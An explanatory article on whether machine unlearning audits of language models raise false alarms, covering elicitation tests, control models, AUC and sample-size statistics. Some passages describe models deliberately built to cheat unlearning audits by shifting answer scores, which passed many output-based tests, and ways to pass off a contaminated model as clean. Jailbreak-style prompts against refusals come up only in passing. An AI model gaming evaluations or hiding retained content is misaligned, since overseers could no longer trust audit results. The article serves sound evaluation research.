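# Do machine unlearning audits raise false alarms? Testing elicitation methods on models that never learned the content

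## What an unlearning audit tests and what counts as a false alarm

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen content from a trained model without changing its other abilities. Most recent work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from enormous collections of text and can sometimes repeat parts of it. An unlearning audit checks whether the removal worked. The auditor tries to get the model to produce the content, and treats success as a sign that it was never removed.

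Machine unlearning research began with privacy concerns. The European Union's data protection regulation, its British counterpart and California's privacy law all let people demand the deletion of their personal data (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*). *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google alone received 3.2 million deletion requests between 2014 and 2019. An inspector can confirm with a simple query that a record has left a database. But a model trained on that record still carries its influence, which the inspector can only assess in terms of probabilities.

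Copyright is another motive. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) report in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the alleged unauthorised use of their content. Safety is also a motive, because a model may hold knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers usually train models to refuse requests for such knowledge, but people keep finding prompts that get round the refusals. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* for removing the knowledge itself, so that an attacker who defeats the refusals gets nothing useful. Their benchmark, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), consists of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security.

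### Retraining and its cheaper substitutes

The sure way to remove content is to train a new model from scratch without it. Researchers call this exact unlearning, and the term also covers any shortcut that provably produces the same distribution of possible models. The definition refers to a distribution because training involves chance, so one procedure can produce many slightly different models. Xu and colleagues note that agreement on a finite list of prompts does not establish that two distributions match.

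Hardly anyone can afford to retrain a large model for each request. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) used a version of Meta's Llama 2 that had taken more than 184,000 GPU-hours to train. They fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) for about one GPU-hour to remove the Harry Potter novels. When asked who Harry Potter is, the altered model answered that he is a British actor, writer and director. Other researchers have since used their task as a benchmark, also called Who's Harry Potter.

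Approximate unlearning edits the existing model to try to approximate the result of retraining. Most of the methods for language models come without a guarantee, which is why audits exist. Feng and colleagues also describe a looser, heuristic kind of unlearning, which aims only for a model that refuses to produce the content. If an auditor extracts the content from such a model, the finding may well be real, since a model can retain knowledge that it refuses to produce.

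### The four models

Every audit begins with a split of the training data into a forget set, which is the part to remove, and a retain set, which is everything else. Training on both gives the original model. Applying an unlearning method to the original model gives the unlearned model, which is the one audited. Running the original training procedure on the retain set alone gives a retrained model, which is the standard for approximate unlearning.

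The last of the four, the never-exposed model, is any model whose training did not include the content. It can be a retrained model, a model whose developer filtered the content out before training, or a model older than the content. This wider category is useful because an auditor often has no retrained model but can find another model that was never trained on the content.

The design of the TOFU benchmark makes it easy to find a model that never learned the content. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the pairs and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since the authors do not exist, a model released before the benchmark cannot know them. Finding such a model is harder for WMDP and Who's Harry Potter, because these tasks start from off-the-shelf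 models that picked up the content somewhere in their original training (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025, *OpenUnlearning*).

The phrase "base model" means different things in different papers. Feng and colleagues use it for the model before unlearning, which has learned the content. In other papers on the same benchmarks, it means the model before fine-tuning taught it the content.

### How auditors look for the content

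An elicitation test is any procedure for drawing content out of a model. In the simplest kind, the auditor asks about the content in plain prompts, rewords the question, or switches language. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked the unlearned Harry Potter model questions in Russian, and it readily gave the facts.

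Other auditors optimise the input, using a search algorithm to find an addition to the prompt that makes the deleted answer as probable as possible. The addition can be a string of ordinary tokens (the word pieces that a model reads) or a few "soft tokens", which are lists of numbers fed directly into the model and need not correspond to any word. In its simplest form, the search needs the deleted answer as its target, so the auditor has to supply the same content that the test is meant to detect.

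Fine-tuning tests change the model itself. In this procedure, called relearning, the auditor briefly trains the unlearned model on a few examples from the forget set or the retain set, then asks about content that was not among them. If the model recovers much of that content after very little training, auditors usually conclude that unlearning had only hidden it.

An auditor using internal probes examines the numbers passed between the model's layers rather than the model's answers. The standard method is to train a small classifier on those numbers and test whether it can identify the right answer, even when the model's output shows no trace of it.

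Membership scores come from privacy research. A model usually predicts records from its training data better than other records, and the auditor expresses that difference as a score. A record that scores above some threshold counts as a member of the training set. Auditors often train "shadow models" on similar data to learn what scores to expect. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that some records are so easy that a model predicts them confidently without having trained on them, and that tests that use less compute tend to wrongly label these records as members.

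### When a positive result means nothing

Extracting a deleted answer from an unlearned model is weak evidence that unlearning failed if the same test also extracts the answer from a model that never saw the content, because the test then produces the answer whether or not the content is present. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, found that optimised inputs drew TOFU answers from models never trained on them about as easily as from unlearned ones.

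A clean model can test positive for several reasons. The test may supply the content it then appears to find, which is called information injection. Distinguishing text the model failed to forget from text the evaluation introduced is a central question in Feng and colleagues' paper. Scoring can also be too generous. Dorna and colleagues give the example of a measure that counts overlapping words, on which a model can score well by matching parts of the answer unrelated to the fact in question.

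The content may also have reached the model from another source. The Russian answers about Harry Potter described him as a fictional character from a series of novels by an English writer. A model retrained on the rest of the web, without the novels, would very probably give the same description. So although those answers are good evidence that the model retains information about who Harry Potter is, they are poor evidence that it retains the text of the books.

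To measure how often a test is wrong, an auditor needs models already known to hold or lack the content. A known-positive control is a model that certainly holds the content, typically the original model. A known-negative control is one that certainly does not, and a never-exposed model is the obvious choice. In an invented example, an auditor tests 20 models of each kind, and a result is positive when the test indicates that the model holds the content.

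| | Model holds the content | Model does not hold the content |
|---|---|---|
| Test reports the content (positive) | 18 true positives | 12 false positives (false alarms) |
| Test does not report it (negative) | 2 false negatives (misses) | 8 true negatives |

Sensitivity is the share of known positives that the test detects, here 18 out of 20, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of known negatives on which the test reports the content anyway: 12 out of 20, or 60%. Specificity is one minus that, so 40%. Someone who published only the left-hand column would appear to have an excellent test. (Twenty models of each kind is a small sample, and the worth of a single positive also depends on how often unlearning fails in the first place.)

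The unlearned model belongs in neither column yet, since finding its column is the purpose of the audit. But the false-positive rate already limits what the audit can show. Lin and colleagues work with a formal guarantee called certified unlearning, in which a number ε (epsilon) measures how far the unlearned model may differ from a retrained one and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for failure. Rearranged, one of their inequalities holds for every possible test:

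chance of flagging the unlearned model ≤ e^ε × (chance of flagging a retrained model) + δ

If unlearning is perfect, ε and δ are both zero, and a test is as likely to flag an unlearned model as a retrained one. A test that flags 60% of retrained models will then also flag 60% of perfectly unlearned ones. The rate of positives on unlearned models therefore counts against the unlearning method only to the extent that it exceeds the rate on retrained models.

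### Papers that use the words the other way round

Some researchers call "successfully unlearned" the positive result. This makes sense if the aim is to confirm deletion, but it swaps false positives and false negatives. An earlier version of *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats the audit as a search for non-members, so a positive means that the record is gone, and a false positive is a record that is still in the model. The 2025 version returns to the usual labels, under which a false positive wrongly suggests that unlearning was incomplete.

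Swapping the labels changes the false-positive rate for the 40 results in the table to 10%, because the two models that held the content and passed now count as the false positives. The 12 clean models that the test flagged become false negatives. Readers therefore need to know what a paper's researchers counted as a positive before they can interpret its false-positive rate.

Xu and colleagues use "specificity" in a second sense, to mean how well an unlearning method spares unrelated information. That is a property of the method and has nothing to do with false alarms.

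### What each error costs

In a false alarm, an audit fails a method that worked or a developer who complied. Under the enforcement scheme that Lin and colleagues model on European practice, an operator who fails an audit pays a fine and must also unlearn more thoroughly, which makes the model less accurate. An operator who had already removed the data would be fined and left with a less accurate model for no reason. False alarms harm research more slowly. If tests that report a failure for every model are repeatedly used on new methods, people will conclude that unlearning does not work and may drop a method that does.

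Repeated testing makes this worse. In the same scheme, the auditor runs several tests and a single failure is enough for a finding of non-compliance. Lin and colleagues call this policy common among regulators, and they give 5% as a usual ceiling for the false-alarm rate of one test. With ten tests at that rate, a fully compliant operator would fail at least one about 40% of the time if the tests' errors were independent. Tests on one model tend to err together, so the real figure would probably be lower, though still well above 5%. The paper's main analysis sets the false-alarm rate to zero for simplicity, and only an appendix relaxes that assumption. The assumption matters for the paper's conclusions about incentives. Unlearning reduces a model's accuracy, and the threat of a fine gives operators a reason to accept the loss. That reason weakens as compliant operators become more likely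 to be fined.

In a miss, the audit clears a model that still holds the content. The person who asked for erasure remains exposed, or the hazardous knowledge remains accessible. Li and colleagues suggest that a provider could offer the unlearned model to the general public and keep the unrestricted one for approved researchers. If the audit missed hazardous knowledge in the unlearned model, the public would have access to it too.

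Misses are a real problem in current practice. Raising the threshold of a membership test reduces false alarms but increases misses, so an auditor who worries only about false alarms will miss more. *SMI* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that the common practice of treating a record as forgotten whenever a membership test doesn't flag it makes unlearning look systematically better than it is. Comparison with a retrained model can also miss retained knowledge. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) found that an unlearned model could match a retrained model on the questions used in unlearning and still hold related facts that those questions didn't cover. They also built models to cheat the audit by lowering the scores of the answers they were meant to forget by a fixed amount, and these models passed a full set of output-based tests in 12 of 45 cases.

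## Choosing a model or text that is known not to have been learned

An auditor needs to decide what the audit is meant to establish before choosing a known negative. "The model has unlearned this article" can mean that the training records left no influence on the model, that the model does not have the knowledge in the article from any source, or only that the model does not output the text. The same model can be a true negative for one of these claims and a true positive for another.

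*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Suppose a developer removes every in-copyright image of Spiderman from the training data and trains a new image generator from scratch. The removed images cannot have influenced this model, so it is a known negative for the claim that they did. It may still draw a recognisable Spiderman, because such models generalise from the rest of their training data. An auditor's test would therefore be correct if it reported that the model has learned what Spiderman looks like.

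The reverse can also happen. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, imagine a model trained without permission on somebody's mathematical reasoning examples. The developer stops it from answering the questions in that dataset, which satisfies the output claim. If the model still solves other hard problems because of what it learned from the examples, their influence remains.

For an influence claim, the reference is a retrained model, and a surviving ability is acceptable if the retrained model has it too. Yoon and colleagues would use the word "unlearning" only for this claim. A knowledge claim needs a reference model that had no access to the facts from any source, and it needs a boundary on what counts as those facts. For example, if a model is to forget that Paris is the capital of France, someone must decide whether it should still be able to say that the Eiffel Tower is in the French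 capital before anyone can label a model as negative. For an output claim, the origin of the text hardly matters, because the test is whether the text appears under the agreed prompts. The main risk of a false alarm is that the prompt supplied the text.

Benchmarks often mix these claims. MUSE, which tests the unlearning of news articles and books, uses a retrained model to judge privacy leakage. But Yoon and colleagues point out that its measures of memorised text and knowledge simply treat a lower score as better. A model that refuses every question scores zero, so it appears to have unlearned more than a retrained model that gives partly correct answers and may score above zero. Several later studies that use TOFU leave out its retrained model and make the same mistake.

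### The available controls

A model retrained without the forget set is the strongest negative for an influence claim, because everything else can stay the same. Yang and Yeung replayed the original training data in the same order, leaving out only the forget facts. Comparing against such a model accounts for the architecture, the rest of the data and anything that can be inferred from that data.

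A single retrained model is still an imprecise reference because training involves chance. When Yang and Yeung repeated the retraining, the scores of nine facts in ten moved by less than 0.93 nats in the median model family and by less than 2.92 nats in the noisiest. (A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a difference of one nat changes a probability by a factor of about 2.7.) If the gap between an unlearned model and a single retrained one is no larger than these changes, it may be only training noise. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) uses five retrained models with different random seeds for each setting, which is a sensible precaution where the budget allows.

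The compute needed for retraining depends on which stage of training has to be repeated. For TOFU it is a short fine-tuning run, which auditors can skip because a retrained model is already available. *SHRED* (2026), which introduces an unlearning method, reports that TOFU, MUSE and a suite called Hubble all supply one. Repeating the original pretraining takes far more compute. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) needed 15 days on eight H100 processors for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They estimate that a model with 7 billion, trained on proportionally as much data, would take several weeks on 128 processors.

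A developer can also filter a whole topic out of the data before pretraining. This suits a claim about knowledge better, because the filter selects documents by subject rather than from a list of records. Filtering took less than 1% of the training computation for the 6.9-billion-parameter models that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) released with *Deep Ignorance*, but pretraining a model still takes a lot of computation. The control is therefore practical mainly when someone has already published a filtered model and a matching unfiltered one. The filter can also miss relevant documents and remove harmless ones. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents, so the two models differ by much more than a typical forget set.

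The easiest way to get a whole model as a control is to use one released before the content existed. Feng and colleagues chose Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, for some of their TOFU experiments because it came out before the benchmark. But an older model may differ from the audited one in size, architecture and general ability, and any of these can change how it responds to a test. If the older model is bad at answering questions, the test will find nothing for that reason, even if it would raise false alarms on a more capable model.

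An auditor with no second model can test the audited model on invented facts. Yang and Yeung made up facts of the same kind as those in the forget set, so no model had ever learned them. For each fact in both sets, they measured how far the model's loss (its error in predicting the text) had moved from that of the base model, which had learned neither set. They then tested whether the loss relative to the base model was significantly lower on the forget facts than on the invented ones. Unlearning often damages a model generally, but this should affect both sets of scores alike because they come from the same model. The test worked well on their own data, flagging the original model in all 45 combinations of model and random seed and the retrained model in only one.

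The same test did not work on TOFU because the invented facts were harder to guess than the forgotten ones. The retrained model had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten answers, because it had learned the dataset's style from the other authors. A fair comparison required a similar loss on newly invented questions, but the loss on such questions was about 8. The test rejected all 16 unlearned models in each of three runs. Given these figures, it would very probably have rejected the retrained model too.

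Random strings avoid any doubt about whether the content was in the training data. Chen and colleagues drew each character independently, so the chance that a model had seen the string was negligible and the earlier characters did not help predict the next. A test that classifies such a string as learned is certainly wrong. Passing this check is weaker evidence that the test is reliable, because a test that raises no false alarms on random strings may still raise them on ordinary prose.

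The last control, random assignment, is as strong as any of these but has to be set up before training. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) used it for *Hubble*, a family of open models with 1 or 8 billion parameters. They randomly assigned book passages, biographies and test questions to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data. Texts with zero copies are the known negatives. They differ from the trained texts only by chance, so topic, date or difficulty cannot systematically explain a difference in scores. The suite also includes standard models trained without any of the inserted texts.

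Training data can only be randomised before a model is trained, but a developer at that stage can plant controls with little effect on the model's performance. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments inside a single training run by changing 1.8% of the training tokens. The resulting model answered 55.15% of a set of held-out benchmark questions correctly, against 55.51% for the same model without the experiments. However, random assignment cannot remove other copies of a held-out text that were already in the data.

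### How a supposed negative turns out positive

Near-copies are the most common problem. Before training, Wei and colleagues searched their corpus for matches to the texts they planned to insert and removed 7,540 documents, less than 0.002% of the total. They discarded some short texts because those had too many chance matches. For news, they used Wikipedia passages about events that postdate the corpus, which made accidental copies less likely.

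Benchmarks can also leak into later models. TOFU's questions about invented authors have been on the web since early 2024, so an off-the-shelf model may already have seen them. Chen and colleagues concede in a footnote that nobody can guarantee the questions are absent from models published after the benchmark, which include Llama 3, one of the two base models in their own study. Whether a model could have seen the questions depends on when its developer stopped collecting data, including data for later fine-tuning, and developers do not always publish that date.

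Facts that follow from other facts are harder to deal with, because searching for copies won't find them. Yang and Yeung prove that an auditor can't always judge forgetting correctly from measurements of the unlearned models and the invented facts. Their proof compares two cases in which these measurements are the same. In one, the retained data imply the deleted fact, so a retrained model would still give it a fairly high probability. In the other, they don't, and a retrained model would give it a low probability. The right standard for "forgotten" differs between the two, but an auditor who sees only the measurements has to apply the same standard to both and will be wrong in one. The proof assumes that no unlearned model would be adequate in both cases, and it leaves open whether an auditor with other kinds of access, such as to the model's internals or training procedure, could do better.

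TOFU has a related weakness. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on questions about some of the invented authors, and it got better at answering questions about others it had not been trained on. A model can therefore stop being a clean negative for a TOFU forget set without training on any record from it.

### Passages that models complete after their removal

The best evidence on how far a retrained model can be from one that never learned the text comes from Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models of four sizes from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text, using the GPT-2 architecture. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and kept the passages where it produced the next 25 exactly. The smallest model completed 76,648 passages and the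 largest 175,813.

Next they removed those passages from the data and trained new models on what was left. The filter deleted any 50-token stretch of training text that shared a run of *n* consecutive tokens with a memorised passage, so it deleted only exact copies at *n* = 50 but needed just a five-token match at *n* = 5. They then gave the new models the same openings. The table shows the share of the removed passages that each retrained model still completed word for word.

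| Model size (parameters) | Exact copies removed (*n* = 50) | *n* = 20 | *n* = 10 | *n* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 304 million | 47.9% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| 774 million | 40.1% | 9.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| 1.6 billion | 40.1% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| 2.8 billion | 40.7% | 8.7% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

After exact removal, the models still completed 40% or more of the passages, which is about 60,000 passages for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. Removing partial matches greatly reduced completions, but the strictest filter (*n* = 5) kept only 69% of the training tokens, compared with about 98% at *n* = 10. A model trained on a corpus that has lost almost a third of its text is a doubtful stand-in for "the same model without the forget set".

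The kind of text in the surviving completions also changed. After exact removal, they included a definition of dyslexia, a description of a garden plant and much website boilerplate, such as a genealogy site's standard paragraph with a different surname filled in. With *n* = 20, one was a clause of the United States Constitution. With *n* = 5, most were patterns that need little memory: multiplication tables, alphabetical indexes, numbered headings and lists of dates. A few still required knowledge, including a list of American presidents with their terms of office.

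To check this shift, Liu and colleagues tested the surviving passages on the original GPT-2 XL and on another model trained on a separate part of the web data, and asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro whether each passage merely continued a pattern. All three measures rose as the filter became stricter.

To find the source of some completions, they also searched the whole training set for near-copies of six randomly chosen passages, counting any stretch of text that differed by fewer than 20 token edits. They found near-copies of all six. The Sixth Amendment, for example, appeared elsewhere with a few words left out or a comma missing. Six passages are a small sample (the search took a lot of computation), but the result fits the rest of the evidence. They found no case in which a model seemed to have composed a removed passage from unrelated material.

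Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the exact-removal condition in 2025 as one of ten experiments in a single training run. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open model whose full training data is public, on 210 billion tokens. They sampled 1,000 passages that a late checkpoint of the original model completed word for word, then substituted other text for every training sequence containing an exact copy. They also scanned the material inserted for the other nine experiments to make sure that it didn't put any removed passage back.

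The retrained model completed 74.4% of the 1,000 passages according to the paper's main text, but only "above 60%" according to its appendix. Both figures are well above the 40% in the earlier study. Many of the memorised passages were software licences, which exist in many slightly different copies, and this may explain much of the difference. The replication confirms that exact removal fails, but Bordt and Pawelczyk did not try the stricter filters, so it does not show how quickly the completions disappear under broader removal.

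Both studies started from passages that a model had already memorised, so these percentages are not false-positive rates for text in general. Models tend to memorise text that occurs many times, often with small variations, so a forget set of ordinary documents would probably give far fewer completions. However, memorised passages are the ones people are most likely to ask a developer to remove.

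### False alarms or real knowledge?

If the claim is that the deleted records left no influence, these completions are false alarms. The researchers removed the exact copies and retrained the model from scratch, so those copies cannot be the cause. An unlearned model that still completes 40% of its memorised forget passages may therefore have done as well as retraining, while one that completes none of them has gone beyond retraining, perhaps by suppressing the text.

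If the claim concerns knowledge, most of the same completions are correct detections. A model that continues the Sixth Amendment word for word knows the text, having learned it from near-copies in its training data. Multiplication tables are less clear, because a model can continue one by following a pattern, so the completion is weak evidence that it learned any particular document. If the claim concerns output, every completion is a true positive, because the model produced the text. Liu and colleagues conclude that unlearning alone may not stop a model from generating a given passage. For much the same reason, Bogen and colleagues put "gold standard" in quotation marks when they discuss retraining.

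Even the first group may not be false alarms. If the request was to remove a work and not just one file, a near-copy of an article seems equivalent to the original for any purpose its owner cares about. The developer therefore removed too little, and the retrained model was never a negative. The remedy is to define the forget set as a group of similar texts, as Liu and colleagues suggest for membership tests, and to retrain without the whole group. But somebody then has to decide how similar a text must be to belong to the group, and the table shows that this choice can change the share of completions from 40% to 1%.

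No rule based on matching runs of tokens can fully establish that a model has not learned a text. In a second set of experiments, Liu and colleagues took texts newer than the models they were using and produced up to 2,000 garbled versions of each, for instance by replacing tokens at random or switching letters between upper and lower case. They designed these versions to share no long run of tokens with the original. After brief fine-tuning on them, several models could reproduce the original almost or entirely word for word. A developer could use this method to pass off a contaminated model as clean, and an auditor who searched the training data for matching runs would not detect it.

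### Checks before relying on a negative

An auditor can catch most of these problems in advance. The first four checks concern the content, and the other two concern the control model.

1. Search the training data for near-copies as well as exact ones, and repeat the search with shorter matching runs. If the number of matches rises sharply, the content exists in many variants and exact removal will not produce a clean negative. Include data that the developer added late in training.

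2. Ask the supposed negative about the content in plain prompts, before applying any stronger test. Correct answers above the rate expected from guessing point to a leak, a deducible fact or a badly written question. A model with closed training data may allow no other check.

3. Try the passages on an unrelated model with different training data. If it completes them too, they are probably predictable or very widely copied. Report those passages separately, because dropping them without notice would make the test look more specific than it is.

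4. Estimate whether the remaining data give the fact away. Yang and Yeung put the supporting evidence into the base model's prompt, measure its loss on the fact, and subtract the loss of the original model, which learned the fact directly. A difference near zero means that the fact is deducible and that invented facts are not a fair comparison. In 25 controlled cases the estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true gap between the retrained and original models, but it was off by 1.7 nats on average. It can therefore separate clear cases and should not decide close ones.

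5. Compare the negative with the audited model on unrelated tasks. A control that answers nothing correctly will rarely trigger a test, and the false-positive rate will look better than it should.

6. Put the retrained model through every pass mark in the audit. Yang and Yeung originally required an unlearned model to stay within fixed limits on lost knowledge and on side effects after relearning. Their retrained model met the full standard in only 1 of 45 cases. Even the original model, which had lost nothing, met the limit on lost knowledge in only 4, so they abandoned the fixed limits and set new ones from the retrained model's own scores.

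## How many negatives are needed and how to compute the false-positive rate

To compute the false-positive rate, the auditor fixes the whole procedure in advance, including the threshold and the number of attempts, and runs it on every negative that passes these checks. The rate is the fraction of those negatives that the procedure flags. The closest published work instead reports the area under the ROC curve (AUC), and a high AUC is easy to mistake for a low false-positive rate.

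### Sixty models with known answers

Dorna and colleagues tested which unlearning metrics can separate models that have the target knowledge from models that don't. They used Llama-3.2 1B, a small Meta model, and forget10, the TOFU task with 20 authors to forget. They trained 30 models with the content about those authors and 30 without it.

Each group of 30 combines three datasets, five learning rates and two checkpoints, saved after 5 and 10 passes through the data. The positives all learned the facts about the 20 authors, either from the original question-and-answer pairs, from paraphrased answers, or from Wikipedia-style biographies. The negatives were all trained on the retain set. A third were trained on nothing else, a third were also trained on the forget questions with wrong answers, and a third were also trained on biographies of real celebrities. These additions make it harder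 for a metric to do well just by detecting that a model was trained on the questions or the biography format.

The researchers then scored every model with 12 metrics and computed an AUC for each metric. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. With 30 positives and 30 negatives, there are 900 pairs, so an AUC of 0.95 means the positive scored higher in about 855 of them.

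In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) repeated the test with the same 12 metrics, seven others and a new score. They compute the new score by moving the audited model's internal states into the original model. The table gives both sets of results for the 12 shared metrics.

| Metric | What it measures | AUC, Dorna and colleagues | AUC, Lee and colleagues |
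|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Ratio | Probability of a right answer relative to a similar wrong one | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Min-K | Membership score from the least probable tokens | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| LOSS | Membership score from the average prediction error | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Extraction Strength | How little of the answer the model needs in order to complete the rest | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| ZLib | LOSS adjusted for how far the text can be compressed | 0.92 | 0.87 |
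| Exact Memorization | Share of answer tokens predicted correctly | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Paraphrased ROUGE | Word overlap, using paraphrases | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Jailbreak ROUGE | Word overlap after a prompt that discourages refusal | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Probability | Probability of the exact answer | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Min-K++ | Min-K with standardised token scores | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| ROUGE | Word overlap with the true answer | 0.79 | 0.72 |
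| Paraphrased Probability | Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The new score had the highest AUC, at 0.971. The seven other additions ranged from 0.648 to 0.927.

Eight of the 12 shared metrics did worse the second time, and Exact Memorization dropped the most. The two teams may have computed some metrics slightly differently, but chance could also account for differences of this size. With 30 positives and 30 negatives, the standard error is about 0.03 for an AUC of 0.95 and about 0.06 for an AUC of 0.79, using a standard approximation that treats the models as independent. The new score's lead over Truth Ratio is smaller than one standard error, although comparing two metrics on the same models cancels some of the noise. Dorna and colleagues concluded in slides on their work that "no metric is truly faithful or robust". "Faithful" means a high AUC in this test, while "robust"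 refers to separate experiments in which they compressed or fine-tuned the models and measured how much each metric changed.

In *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) applied the design to models that read images as well as text. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B and a benchmark whose questions pair pictures with facts about people. Three positive and three negative datasets, each with five learning rates, gave 15 positive and 15 negative training configurations. The 13 metrics had AUCs from 0.586 to 0.991, and several performed very differently than they had on text-only models. Truth Ratio fell to 0.81 and Min-K++ to 0.59, while the version of ROUGE in this study reached 0.87. An auditor therefore can't assume that a metric that worked on one model and dataset will work on another.

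Accuracy on classification questions was one of the weakest metrics in that study, with an AUC of 0.604, probably because the two reference models scored so similarly. The model trained on everything answered 38.8% of the classification questions on the forget set correctly, and the retrained model answered 36.7%. A threshold low enough to flag the first model would almost certainly flag the second as well.

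### Why an AUC is not a false-positive rate

An AUC summarises how a metric ranks models across all thresholds, but an audit uses one threshold. Two metrics with the same AUC can have different false-positive rates even if an auditor sets both thresholds by the same rule.

Two sets of scores can have the same AUC but different false-positive rates. Suppose a metric scores 30 positives and 30 negatives and puts 45 of the 900 positive-negative pairs in the wrong order, for an AUC of 0.95. If three negatives each score above 15 of the positives and everything else is in order, the threshold with the fewest errors catches every positive but flags those three negatives, for a false-positive rate of 10%. If instead three positives each score below 15 of the negatives, the best threshold misses those three positives and flags no negatives, so the false-positive rate is zero.

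Converting an AUC into a false-positive rate therefore needs an assumption about the shape of the scores. A common one is that the scores of both groups follow normal curves of the same width, with the positives' average *d* standard deviations above the negatives'. The difference between a random positive and a random negative then has a mean of *d* and a standard deviation of √2, which gives AUC = Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A threshold midway between the averages lies *d*/2 above the negatives' average. The share of negatives beyond it is

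false-positive rate = Φ(−*d*/2) = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(AUC)/√2)

For an AUC of 0.95, *d* is 2.33, so the threshold is 1.16 standard deviations above the negatives' average, and about 12% of negatives exceed it. The next table applies the formula to four of the AUCs above. Its last column shows the result if the auditor instead raises the threshold until only 5% of negatives exceed it.

| AUC | False-positive rate, threshold midway | Sensitivity if the false-positive rate is 5% |
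|---|---|---|
| 0.97 (activation patching) | 9% | 85% |
| 0.95 (Truth Ratio) | 12% | 75% |
| 0.92 (Extraction Strength) | 16% | 63% |
| 0.79 (ROUGE) | 28% | 31% |

These rates are illustrations, not measurements. Real scores may be skewed or bunched at zero, in which case the true rates could be much higher or lower. Under the table's assumptions, even with a metric whose AUC is 0.92, an auditor would either fail about one clean model in six or miss more than a third of the models that still hold the content.

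All three papers plot the scores of the two pools, but none reports in its text or tables the share of negatives that exceed the chosen threshold. Anyone with a suitable graphics card could calculate it for the original study, because Dorna and colleagues released the models in both pools. Scoring them is quick, as Lee and colleagues computed five memorisation metrics in 28 seconds per model at this size.

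### How many negatives are enough

Suppose that an auditor runs a test on 30 negatives and it flags none. The observed false-positive rate is zero, but the true rate could still be appreciable. If the test flagged clean models at a rate *p*, the chance of no false alarm in *n* independent negatives would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

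If a test raises no false alarms on 30 negatives, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its false-positive rate is 9.5%. A test with a true rate above that would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of raising no false alarms on all 30. When there are no false alarms among *n* negatives, 3/*n* is a quick estimate of the bound.

One false alarm raises the bound to 14.9%, and three raise it to 23.9%. The next table gives the number of negatives needed to show that the false-positive rate is below a chosen limit.

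| Limit on the false-positive rate | Negatives needed if none is flagged | Negatives needed if one is flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The auditor has to choose the number of models in advance. Someone who plans for 59, gets one false alarm and then starts again with 59 new models has tested 118 and must count them all.

Training this many negatives is feasible for small models. Dorna and colleagues report that experiments with the 1B model take 15 minutes. If training one negative takes about that long, 59 would take around 15 hours on one processor and 299 about three days. For a model that takes weeks to pretrain, even a second retrained model may be impractical. The auditor can then report the number of negatives and the resulting bound, however wide, or use held-out texts as the negatives, though the result would then apply only to a single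 model.

The bounds also assume that the negatives are independent, and the 30 in the original study are not. The two checkpoints at each learning rate appear to come from the same training run, so there are probably only 15 runs. If both checkpoints of a run always gave the same result, the 30 models would be no more informative than 15, and zero false positives would leave an upper bound of 18% on the false-positive rate. All the runs also start from the same base model and use the same retain set, so adding more of them would not show how the test behaves on a different base model.

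### Why 400 questions are not 400 negatives

If the audit gives one verdict per model, each retrained model supplies only one result for the false-positive rate. Putting all 400 questions of the forget10 task to one retrained model still gives only one result, so it would be wrong to report the rate as "out of 400".

Errors on different questions also share causes. A retrained model that has learned TOFU's style from the remaining authors will assign somewhat higher probability to all the forgotten answers. If that pushes one answer over the threshold, it will probably push many others over too. Another retrained model, with a different random seed or learning rate, might stay below the threshold on nearly all of them.

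According to a formula from survey statistics, *m* questions put to the same model give about as much information as *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between the results for any two questions. So 400 questions are equivalent to about 10 independent ones if the correlation is 0.1, and to about 80 if it is only 0.01. An auditor with only one model cannot estimate the correlation, because doing so requires seeing how results vary between models.

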